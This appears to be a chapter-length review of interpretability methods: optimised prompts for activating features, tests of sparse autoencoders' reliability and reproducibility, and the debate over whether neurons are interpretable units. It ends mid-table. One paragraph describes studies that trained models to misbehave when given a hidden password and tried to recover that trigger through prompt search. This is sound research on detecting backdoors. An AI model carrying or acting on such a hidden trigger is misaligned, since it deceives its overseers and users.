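GCG usually produces gibberish. Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO), the method Thompson and colleagues introduced, also rewards text that a language model finds likely. For a prompt t of n tokens, it maximises:

L(t) = f(t) − λ × (1/n) Σ −log p(tᵢ | earlier tokens)

Here f(t) is the activation, p is the probability the model assigns to each token, and λ sets how much fluency counts. The average of −log p is the cross-entropy, which is lower for more fluent text. Suppose prompt A has an activation of 8 and a cross-entropy of 7, and prompt B has an activation of 6 and a cross-entropy of 4. Prompt A scores higher when λ = 0.5 (4.5 to 4), but prompt B scores higher when λ = 1 (2 to 1).

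Since the best λ varies from one feature to another, EPO uses several at once:

1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens, and choose eight values of λ between 0.1 and 10.
2. Use the one-hot gradient to list 512 promising tokens for each position in each prompt.
3. Make 32 variants of each prompt, each with one token swapped.
4. Run the model on all 256 variants and keep the best one for each λ.
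5. Repeat 300 times. Every 30 rounds, discard all but one prompt, to help the search escape from local maxima.

The result is a range of prompts, from fluent text with a moderate activation to nonsense with a high one. But a single run isn't reliable. In 60 runs on the "example" neuron, the highest activation per run varied from 2.4 to 10.2.

*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) tries to make the search less dependent on luck. It first builds prompts from tokens to which the model assigns high probability, keeping the prompts that activate the latent most. It then alternates between choosing token swaps from the gradient and from the model's own predictions, and keeps three groups of prompts separate so that they don't all become variants of one prompt. Cardoso and colleagues tested it on 486 latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. It reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4%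 of them, and than EPO on 78.6%. Each run took about 80 seconds on one graphics processor.

EPO beat GCG on only 36.8% of latents in this test. In *ContextBench*, however, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) found that EPO beat GCG on 92.4% of 205 latents. The results probably differ because Graham and colleagues counted only prompts within a normal range of fluency, which excluded most of GCG's, while Cardoso and colleagues ignored fluency when comparing activations and took the best of six independent GCG prompts.

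It isn't clear that making prompts more fluent is worth the loss in activation. Three raters, one of them an author of *ADAPT*, judged prompts for 60 latents on a five-point scale, from no visible pattern to an obvious one that matched the corpus examples. For GCG's prompts, ratings rose with activation (a correlation of 0.645), and a fluency penalty didn't noticeably improve them. Stronger penalties also lowered the activations that GCG reached. ADAPT's prompts had the highest ratings, but ADAPT applies its own penalty late in the run, and this experiment didn't test whether that helps. The raters had also already seen a description and the top passages for each latent, so they only had to recognise a known pattern in the prompts, which is much easier than discovering one.

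### What a search finds and what it costs

Optimised prompts are most useful for finding inputs that are rare in the corpus or absent from it. Prompts optimised with EPO showed that the "example" neuron responds to misspellings such as "exmaple", and responds more strongly to "i.e. for example" than to either phrase alone. This suggests that the neuron adds up evidence from several phrases, which would be hard to work out from ordinary text. At a typical level of fluency, the neuron's activation was 1 to 1.5 higher on EPO's prompts than on the passages that activated it most in 500 million tokens.

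Optimised prompts can also correct a latent's description. Graham and colleagues found a latent whose top passages suggested that it responded to recent celebrities, but prompts naming famous people from the past activated it more. Another had a misleading published description and responded mostly to the number "1". For 95.1% of latents, EPO found prompts that produced stronger activation than the best corpus passage, compared with 17.3% for GPT-4o, which wrote prompts from the descriptions and top passages.

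This advantage doesn't extend to every target. For random directions in Pythia-12B's residual stream, Thompson and colleagues found that a search of 100 million tokens did slightly better than EPO once they excluded unnatural prompts. Changing one token at a time also fails when the target responds only to a whole phrase. Graham and colleagues trained models to misbehave when given a password, then used EPO to look for the password by maximising the logits for the bad behaviour. It found a one-word password in 5.1% of attempts and never found a longer one. Because EPO optimises every prompt for maximum activation, none of the prompts would show what the "example" neuron does at an activation of 3.

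The compute required depends mainly on how many features a researcher wants to study. One pass over a corpus can record every latent in a layer, so the compute per latent falls as the number of latents grows, but each optimised prompt needs its own search. At 80 seconds each, searching for all 16,000 or so latents in one Gemma 2 2B layer would take about 15 days on one processor. For a few latents, or for a direction whose activations nobody has yet recorded over a corpus, the search takes much less compute than a corpus pass. It also works for combinations of features that a corpus may hardly contain. When Cardoso and colleagues maximised a latent for Marvel films together with one for magnets, the resulting prompt included the words "Stark magnet".

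## Checking a sparse autoencoder before relying on it

An SAE can have thousands of latents with clear descriptions and still be a poor guide to the model. It may leave out information the model uses, or contain latents that a second training run wouldn't produce. Several checks can reveal these problems, and at least the quick ones are worth running before spending weeks on a particular latent.

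### Putting the reconstruction back into the model

A low squared error doesn't guarantee that the SAE has kept what matters, because a small part of an activation can have a large effect on the model's output. The usual test is to run the model on ordinary text, replace the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions, and measure how much the model's cross-entropy loss on the text rises.

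Many papers convert this rise into a score called loss recovered:

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with SAE − original loss) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

The "loss with zeros" is the loss when every activation at that layer is zero. Zeroing the residual stream erases everything the model has computed so far, which raises the loss so much that almost any SAE scores well. If the original loss is 2.0, the loss with the SAE is 2.2 and the loss with zeros is 12, the score is 1 − 0.2/10, or 98%.

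The largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 scores 98.2% on this measure. They thought such scores were misleading, and instead estimated how much compute it would take to train a model that predicts text only as well as GPT-4 does with the SAE inserted. Their estimate was about 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can recover 98% of the loss and still leave a model equivalent to one trained with about 15% of the original compute, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. Suppose loss is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is training compute, so that ten times as much compute lowers the loss by only about 11%. If the SAE raises the loss from 2.0 to 2.2, that is equivalent to dividing the compute by 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7.

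Compute equivalents are harder to calculate because they require losses from similar models trained with different amounts of compute. A researcher without these losses can report the rise in loss itself and compare it with the rise from replacing each activation with its average, a more demanding baseline than replacing it with zero. Anyone following features through several layers should also insert all the SAEs at once, because their errors can accumulate.

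Changing the model instead of the SAE can repair some of the damage. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, fine-tuned language models around SAEs from the Gemma Scope collection and reduced the added loss by 30% to 55%. However, the researcher is then studying a slightly different model.

Even perfect reconstruction doesn't prove that an SAE's latents are useful. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent at a time could reconstruct every activation exactly by giving each its own latent. Such an SAE would only list the activations without explaining them.

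### Splitting, absorption and dictionary size

Larger dictionaries can split one latent into several. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. In a larger SAE it split into three, for letters, digits and encoded text. The split does little harm if the researcher finds all three, but someone who uses only the "digits" latent to detect base64 will miss much of it.

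Absorption, which left the earlier "animal" latent inactive on dogs, is harder to notice. Similarly, a latent for words that start with L may not activate on "lion" if the SAE has a separate "lion" latent. The top-activating passages for the L latent will all contain words starting with L, so its description will look correct. To find the exceptions, a researcher has to collect words that fit the description and check which ones don't activate the latent.

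First letters make a good test because the right answers are known. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, used them to look for splitting and absorption in Gemma Scope. They trained probes that could use only k latents, and raised k one at a time. Suppose one latent responds to words starting with a capital L, another to words starting with a small l, and each covers half the cases. A probe using one of them has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 score (2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)) is 0.67. With both latents, the score is 1. A jump like this is evidence of splitting, and they found one for L but not for N. Splitting was more common in sparser SAEs, and absorption was more common in sparser or wider ones.

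Some researchers had hoped that a large enough SAE would find the model's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if the set is unique and complete and its units can't be divided further.

Leask and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are complete by moving latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones, a method they call stitching. Suppose the activation is (1, 1) and the small SAE reconstructs it as (1, 0), with a squared error of 1. Adding a latent that contributes (0, 1) reduces the error to 0, because the latent carries information that the small SAE lacked. Adding one that contributes (0.9, 0.1) gives (1.9, 0.1) and raises the error to 1.62, because the small SAE already had most of that information. They found both kinds of latent in SAEs on GPT-2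 small. The first kind shows that the smaller SAEs were incomplete, so the absence of a latent is weak evidence that the model lacks the feature.

But some latents in the larger SAEs combined several latents from the smaller SAE, so the larger SAEs weren't simply more complete. For example, a model might represent three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can describe any coloured shape with two active at a time. An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", and needs only one active at a time. The sparsity penalty is lower for the second arrangement, even though colour and shape are the more basic features.

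Leask and colleagues also trained a second SAE on the directions in the first SAE's dictionary, to see whether it could break them down further. It split a latent for "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. A latent can recur at every dictionary size and still be divisible, so this result is compatible with the finding by Peng and colleagues that many features keep a match in larger dictionaries. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. For example, a researcher studying how a model recalls facts about Einstein may prefer the "Einstein" latent, while one studying nationality would need "Germany".

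### Training the same autoencoder twice

If an SAE finds features that belong to the model, a second SAE trained on the same data should find most of them too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They matched the latents of two SAEs one-to-one to maximise average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. This threshold is far above chance, because two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions have a cosine similarity close to 0.

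Two SAEs with about 32,000 latents on Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their latents, and two with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even across nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in any one SAE appeared in none of the others. Some of these unshared latents were easy to interpret. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description had a detection score of 0.865. A latent with a good description may therefore not appear in another run.

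Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Latents in SAEs from neighbouring layers may therefore match better than they would if the SAEs had been trained independently.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each latent had a match in another run, again requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The table compares three types of SAE on that layer, each with 16,384 latents. Explained variance is 1 minus the ratio of the SAE's squared error to the squared error from always guessing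 the average activation.

| SAE type | Average active latents | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The older L1 method is the most repeatable of the three but has the worst reconstructions. Someone making claims about individual latents might reasonably accept the worse reconstructions for the sake of repeatability. Longer training helps only up to a point, since about 8% of TopK latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

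Removing unstable latents also did much less damage to the reconstructions and the model's predictions than removing stable ones. This held even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one, to account for unstable latents being active less often. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings in 38.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% for stable ones. Stable latents more often responded to phrases and broader meanings.

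The unstable latents may still be reproducible as a group. Suppose one run learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (0.67, −0.33, 0.67), (0.67, 0.67, −0.33) and (−0.33, 0.67, 0.67). No direction in one set has a cosine above 0.67 with any in the other, so none of the latents match, yet both sets span the same three-dimensional space. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the space spanned by the unstable latents in one run closely approximated the space spanned in others. A researcher could then study or change the whole group instead of a single latent. But by their measure this space has roughly 450 to 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions, so identifying it doesn't narrow the search much. They acknowledge that this explanation may not apply to every unstable latent.

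The amount of training data affects repeatability more than it affects most other measures. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents with a close match in the large-data SAE was 2% after 5 million tokens, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to its final level by then, partly because they measured it as loss recovered with the zero baseline. A 100% match isn't a realistic target, because even two full-length runs with different seeds wouldn't agree completely.

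Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports the same pattern in a tiny transformer trained on modular arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving after about 20 passes through the data, but the similarity between runs kept rising for more than 1,000. Stopping training when the loss levels off may therefore be much too early for anyone interested in particular latents.

Most people don't have the compute to train an SAE several times. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict which latents are stable from a single run. Their best single predictor was crowding, a latent's average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable latent from SAEs trained on Pythia-70M, the stable one was more crowded about 82% of the time. A classifier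 that used crowding and five other simple statistics ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time, while activation frequency alone did so 61% of the time.

Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought an SAE would have more freedom to choose different directions in a crowded region. The crowded latents seem to be the same features in each run, rather than latents that match just because so many directions are nearby. Matched latents were active on the same tokens, with a typical correlation of 0.90, while the second-best matches had almost no correlation.

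The classifier also worked on larger Pythia models. On GPT-2 small it did worse than chance until Lim and colleagues rescaled the six statistics for that model, after which it was right 77% of the time. These figures exclude latents that matched in some runs but not others, which are presumably the hardest to predict. All the runs used the same data order, so the predictions might not hold if the order changed. For someone using a public SAE, crowding is a sensible way to decide which latents to check first.

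### Comparing against partly random autoencoders

An interpretability score of 0.90 means little unless we know what a bad SAE would score. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) prevented parts of the SAE from learning and found that its scores hardly changed. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing.

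Sparse probing tests whether a few latents (here just one) can identify a known property, such as the language of a text. In causal editing, the researchers copied selected latent activations from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language people speak there.

They used three kinds of partly random SAE:

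- With a frozen decoder, each latent keeps the random direction it started with, but the encoder can learn when the latent should be active.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the direction can move, but its cosine with the random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or higher.
- With a frozen encoder, the weights that determine what activates each latent stay random, and the SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

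The table gives results for SAEs on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The explained variance is for JumpReLU SAEs with about 160 active latents. The other scores are for BatchTopK SAEs, with 225 active latents for probing and various numbers for editing.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | – | Up to 0.78 |
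| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

Most of the near-matches come from the soft-frozen version, which is less random than it sounds. If a latent starts in a random direction r and the model has a feature in a perpendicular direction f, the latent can move to 0.8r + 0.6f without breaking the rule. Its cosine with the real feature is then 0.6, whereas two random directions in this layer typically have a cosine of about 0.02. So this SAE can learn quite a lot about the model's features. The two fully frozen versions are better random baselines, and both were much worse at reconstruction and causal editing.

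The probing results are also easy to misread, because a probe uses only the latents' activations. These come from the encoder, so freezing the decoder doesn't make the probe's inputs random. Freezing the encoder does, and the probe still scored 0.65, where guessing would give 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues think this is because some of the tens of thousands of latents will match any given property by chance. About 30% of the frozen encoder's latents also had interpretability scores above 0.7. I think this is the most important result in the paper, because it means finding one latent that fits a concept is weak evidence that the SAE has learned the concept.

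In a separate test, Korznikov and colleagues used artificial data so that they knew the true features. They made activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. All four types of SAE reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones, and TopK recovered 43%. This shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well even when most of its directions are wrong. The percentages may differ in real models, where features are related to one another in ways that these weren't.

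Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs in general. The lesson is to train a frozen version alongside the real one and report the difference between them. Checking repeatability also helps, because when Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the latents could still get high detection scores, but the share of stable latents collapsed.

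### Which benchmark scores to trust

Karvonen and colleagues collected many of these tests in SAEBench, now the standard set of benchmarks for SAEs. Chanin (2026) checked six of SAEBench's measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* He scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds, tracked the scores of other SAEs during training, and compared scores with the right answers on artificial data.

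Two of the measures failed badly, and he recommends that nobody use them. Both involve removing latents and seeing what happens to a probe:

- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased probe, trained for example on data in which every doctor is male. It then removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains a probe for each of several related classes, such as professions. It removes the latents that matter most to one probe and measures whether the other probes still work.

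With 500 latents removed, SCR and TPP scores both fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. On artificial data, Chanin built a perfect SAE from the true features, and SCR at its standard setting ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. TPP scores at the same setting were almost uncorrelated (−0.03) with how closely an SAE's directions matched the true ones.

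The table shows how far apart the scores of two SAEs must be for the difference to be likely to be real, if each SAE is scored once. The estimates come from scoring one Gemma Scope SAE repeatedly.

| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
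| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

If the same noise applies to Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs, one run each is enough to be sure of a 0.03 gap in interpretability but not in sparse probing.

Training adds randomness, so even a low-noise score may not be enough to choose between similar SAEs. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the versions, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several others, including some sparse-probing scores, a different version came out best with each seed. A researcher who trained each version once could easily have published a chance difference as an improvement.

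The most reliable measure was the newer form of sparse probing, which uses 113 datasets instead of five. However, most of the audit used one language model, and Chanin couldn't check interpretability or causal editing against known answers, because both need real text or a real model. These two measures are consistent, but we don't know whether a higher score on either means a better SAE.

### Sparse probes against ordinary probes

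To detect a known property, such as whether a prompt is harmful, a researcher with labelled examples can train a linear probe on the model's activations and may not need an SAE. An SAE probe is a similar classifier that uses the activations of a few SAE latents. It is easier to interpret because each latent has a description, but it can use only the information in those latents.

A small example shows how this restriction can reduce accuracy. Suppose a property shifts the activation by (0.6, 0.8), and each of the two numbers also varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each of two latents measures one of these numbers. The better latent shifts by 0.8, or 1.6 standard deviations, so a threshold halfway along classifies about 79% of examples correctly. A linear probe can combine the two numbers in the best proportions, which increases the shift to 2 standard deviations and the accuracy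 to 84%. An SAE probe with both latents would match the linear probe, but a real property may be spread over far more latents than a sparse probe can use.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) tested whether SAE probes do better when data are poor, as they might because a classifier with few inputs has less opportunity to fit noise. According to Chanin's summary, SAE probes did worse than plain logistic regression when labelled examples were scarce, when some labels were wrong, and when the test data differed from the training data. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported disappointing results on a safety-related probing task, and announced in the post's title that it was giving SAE research a lower priority.

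These results are strong evidence against using an SAE as the default detector for a known property. Anyone who proposes using one should also train a linear probe on the same labels and show what the SAE adds. The benefit may be a readable explanation rather than higher accuracy.

Peng and colleagues give one answer in the title of an earlier paper, *Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts* (2025). A linear probe needs labels, so it can find only concepts someone has thought to look for. Nobody would have trained a probe for diagonally composed pictures before Szokalski and Modrzejewski's latent suggested the idea. An SAE used for discovery doesn't have to be complete or beat a supervised classifier.

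The reply is persuasive, but the other checks are still needed when an SAE is used for discovery. A frozen encoder can also produce latents that look like concepts, so a surprising latent might be an accident of the random weights. A researcher can check whether the latent reappears with another seed, then collect new examples of the proposed concept without using the SAE to select them. If a linear probe trained on those examples can detect the concept in the model's activations, the model carries that information whether or not the latent was a good unit. The probe may also detect the concept better than the latent does.

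## Choosing between neurons and learned features

A sparse autoencoder takes time to train, leaves out part of the activation, and learns partly different latents from each random seed. A network's own neurons avoid these problems because they are already part of the computation. Many researchers gave up on neurons because they seemed impossible to interpret, but in late 2026 several groups argued that this was a mistake.

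### Why researchers left neurons

The best-known evidence against using neurons as units of analysis was a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models looked just as unsuitable. Bricken and colleagues found one in their small transformer that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Most neurons in that model and in GPT-2 XL also scored poorly for interpretability.

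Superposition would explain all this, but it would also mean that the features sharing a neuron have nothing in common except that they rarely occur together. Researchers would then learn very little from studying neurons one at a time, which is why many turned to SAEs.

### A second look at InceptionV1

Nick Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In*, which made the cat-and-car neuron famous, and he started the OpenAI project on GPT-2 XL. He reversed his position in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls a working hypothesis, arguing that he and others had misread the main examples. He now works for Goodfire, which sells interpretability products and so benefits if people believe that models are easy to understand.

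He now interprets the cat-and-car neuron as responding to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. Gao Yunyi (2026), reporting on the essay for the Chinese technology site Leiphone, writes that foxes' faces, flames and V-shaped jets of water also activate it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it. ImageNet contains so many cats and dogs that the older visualisation method added whiskers and fur to its images, which made the neuron look like an animal detector. This explanation is plausible, since Geirhos and colleagues found that the middle layers process the older method's images quite differently from photographs. Cammarata's team instead made the search follow the activations that real images produce. A direct test of the V-shape interpretation would be to measure the neuron's response to plain drawings of a V, then to cat faces with the V-shaped outline hidden.

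*Zoom In* also described a circuit in which a car detector fed into a set of dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah took this as a case of superposition, in which the network stored "car" across unrelated neurons for later layers to read. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. According to Gao Yunyi, the "dog" neurons respond to any symmetrical object that faces the camera, and they pass this information to both the car and dog circuits. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit with the structure that superposition would predict.

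The last layer of InceptionV1 was the hardest to interpret, with almost no readable neurons. Cammarata attributes this to the network's architecture. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with ordinary improvements that help deep layers learn, and found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had broader neurons, such as one for all kinds of car, while the large ones had a separate neuron for each kind.

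The most extreme test reduced one early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Gao Yunyi reports that all ten neurons were readable. One responded to curves and rings, and replaced ten former detectors for curves at different angles.

This experiment is weaker evidence against superposition than it looks. The theory predicts overlap only among rare features, and curves are common in photographs, so it doesn't clearly predict that unrelated features would overlap in this layer. Narrowing a late layer, where features such as dog heads are rarer, would be a better test, and the smaller versions of the whole network partly provide one.

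Old architectures may also explain why other researchers found neurons unhelpful. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares neurons in AlexNet, an early image classifier, with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The components gave more complete explanations, and people in a user study found them easier to interpret. This is a good reason to avoid neurons in AlexNet, but weak evidence about modern networks.

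### Poles and the 90% estimate

For language models, Cammarata counts the jobs of "poles" instead of neurons. A neuron in most recent language models calculates two dot products with its input, a gate g and a second value u, and its activation is:

a = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^−g)

SiLU(g) is close to g when g is large and positive, and close to 0 when g is large and negative. With g = 4, the activation a is about 7.9 if u = 2 and about −7.9 if u = −2. With g = −4, it is close to 0 for both values of u. The neuron then adds a × w to the residual stream, where w is a fixed vector, so the sign of a determines whether the neuron adds or subtracts a multiple of w. The two signs are called the neuron's poles, and different text can activate each one.

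Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

The 90% figure is the share of poles, not neurons, that have a single main job. If a neuron's two poles were independent, only 81% of neurons would have a single main job at both, and even those two jobs could be unrelated. Counting poles separately is reasonable, since adding w and subtracting it have opposite effects on the model. But earlier researchers would have called many of these neurons polysemantic, so part of the improvement since 2023 comes from counting poles instead of neurons.

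Chris Potts of Stanford University described the essay as little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). That seems fair for the 90% figure taken alone, but several groups have since published more detailed measurements.

### What counts as one job

Cammarata thinks that most apparent polysemanticity comes from what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron gradually acquires related meanings during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only the first and last meanings would see no obvious connection and call the neuron polysemantic.

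A patient researcher can find a chain of associations between almost any two things, so a better test is whether a short description predicts new cases. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, who include Cammarata and also work at Goodfire, applied this test to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it. A second model then used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire on a passage. The second model was right 95% of the time when it had to tell activating passages from random text. As with SAE latents, random text is easy to reject, so we would expect a lower score if the alternatives resembled the passages that activate the neuron.

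A second test used the descriptions to simulate strong activations token by token. Replacing a neuron's activations with the simulated ones undid 73% of the reversible damage caused by removing the neuron. For example, if removing a neuron does 10 units of damage and at most 8 are reversible, the simulation would undo about 5.8. This result is more convincing than the 95%, because a description scores well only if it captures something the model uses.

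Tigges and colleagues also looked at which earlier components drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the neuron's activations into "modes" with similar connections. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. They acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) judged neurons by what they add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but in both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John". An automatic description of the neuron, based on when it fires, doesn't mention the name.

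In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is compatible with the older finding that neurons fire on unrelated inputs. A neuron that adds "John" in many unrelated situations has a clear effect on what the model writes next, but someone who wants to know whether a prompt is about hacking can't rely on it.

Many of these arguments treat polysemanticity as evidence of superposition, but *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. For example, two neurons might represent two features along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons change when either feature appears, so both are polysemantic, yet the directions are perpendicular. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees would separate the features completely. Evidence that neurons are readable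 therefore counts against superposition in those neurons, but unreadable neurons wouldn't prove superposition.

Superposition may also occur in one part of a transformer and not in another. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like it in the residual stream, which has to carry many features in relatively few dimensions. She doubts that it occurs in the MLP neurons, partly because interference in both places would create too much noise. If she is right, neurons could be good units of analysis even though the residual stream still needs learned features.

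### Whether weak activations matter

Most neurons look simpler if one ignores their weak activations. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that also activates weakly for other voyages and steam engines. He estimates from small samples that about 97% of neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures if one considers only strong activations.

Many weak activations could still add up to a large effect. If 1,000 weak neurons each add 0.002 to a logit difference and ten strong ones each add 0.1, the weak ones contribute 2 in total and the strong ones 1. Tigges and colleagues tested for this in a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLPs and a router sends each token to a few of them. Removing the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations together on each forward pass raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

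By the earlier rough conversion from loss to training compute, a 2.9% rise in loss is equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of about 1.8. That isn't trivial, but it is much smaller than the roughly tenfold cut for the GPT-4 SAE.

However, the 92.2% excludes neurons in the shared expert, which each layer of this model has in addition to the experts that the router chooses. The shared expert processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement with the shared expert included and found that Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. For the same rise in loss, ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12%, which is still fairly sparse.

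The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends mostly legal text to one expert, a neuron there that fires on any long word will seem to be about law. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens into groups with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group hasn't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the router's choice depends much less on the token itself.

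Average loss is also a poor test of rare behaviour. If removing weak activations raises the loss from 2 to 12 on one token in 100,000, the average rises by only 0.0001. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) makes a similar point about the choice of text and asks for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. This is the most useful criticism for safety, because ordinary text may not reveal dangerous behaviour.

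### Whether sparse means understandable

A year before the Goodfire work, researchers at the non-profit laboratory Transluce found that a few hundred neurons can account for a simple behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B, choosing between verbs such as "is" and "are" (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*). Earlier comparisons with SAEs had used the components of an MLP's output vector, which has no privileged basis. Using the neurons' activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating each neuron's effect closed most of the remaining gap with SAEs.

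When Arora and colleagues set all but about 200 neurons to their average activations, the model preferred the right verb almost as strongly as before. When they averaged out those 200 instead, the preference nearly vanished. These counts treat the same neuron at two token positions as two neurons.

They then asked a chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found 257 important neurons. They manually picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling the activations of each group except "state" changed the model's top answer, and suppressing the "Texas" group made it name the capitals of other states. Across 50 similar questions, scaling a single "say a capital" neuron usually switched the answer from the capital to the state.

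These effects are causal, but the readable explanation covers only 23 of the 257 neurons, and the researchers chose those 23 based on their descriptions. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

The problem may get worse as models grow. inneratom-ai fixed the allowed rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each of 23 models had to keep per token. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed grew about twentyfold. The table gives the results for the four model families without a router.

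| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
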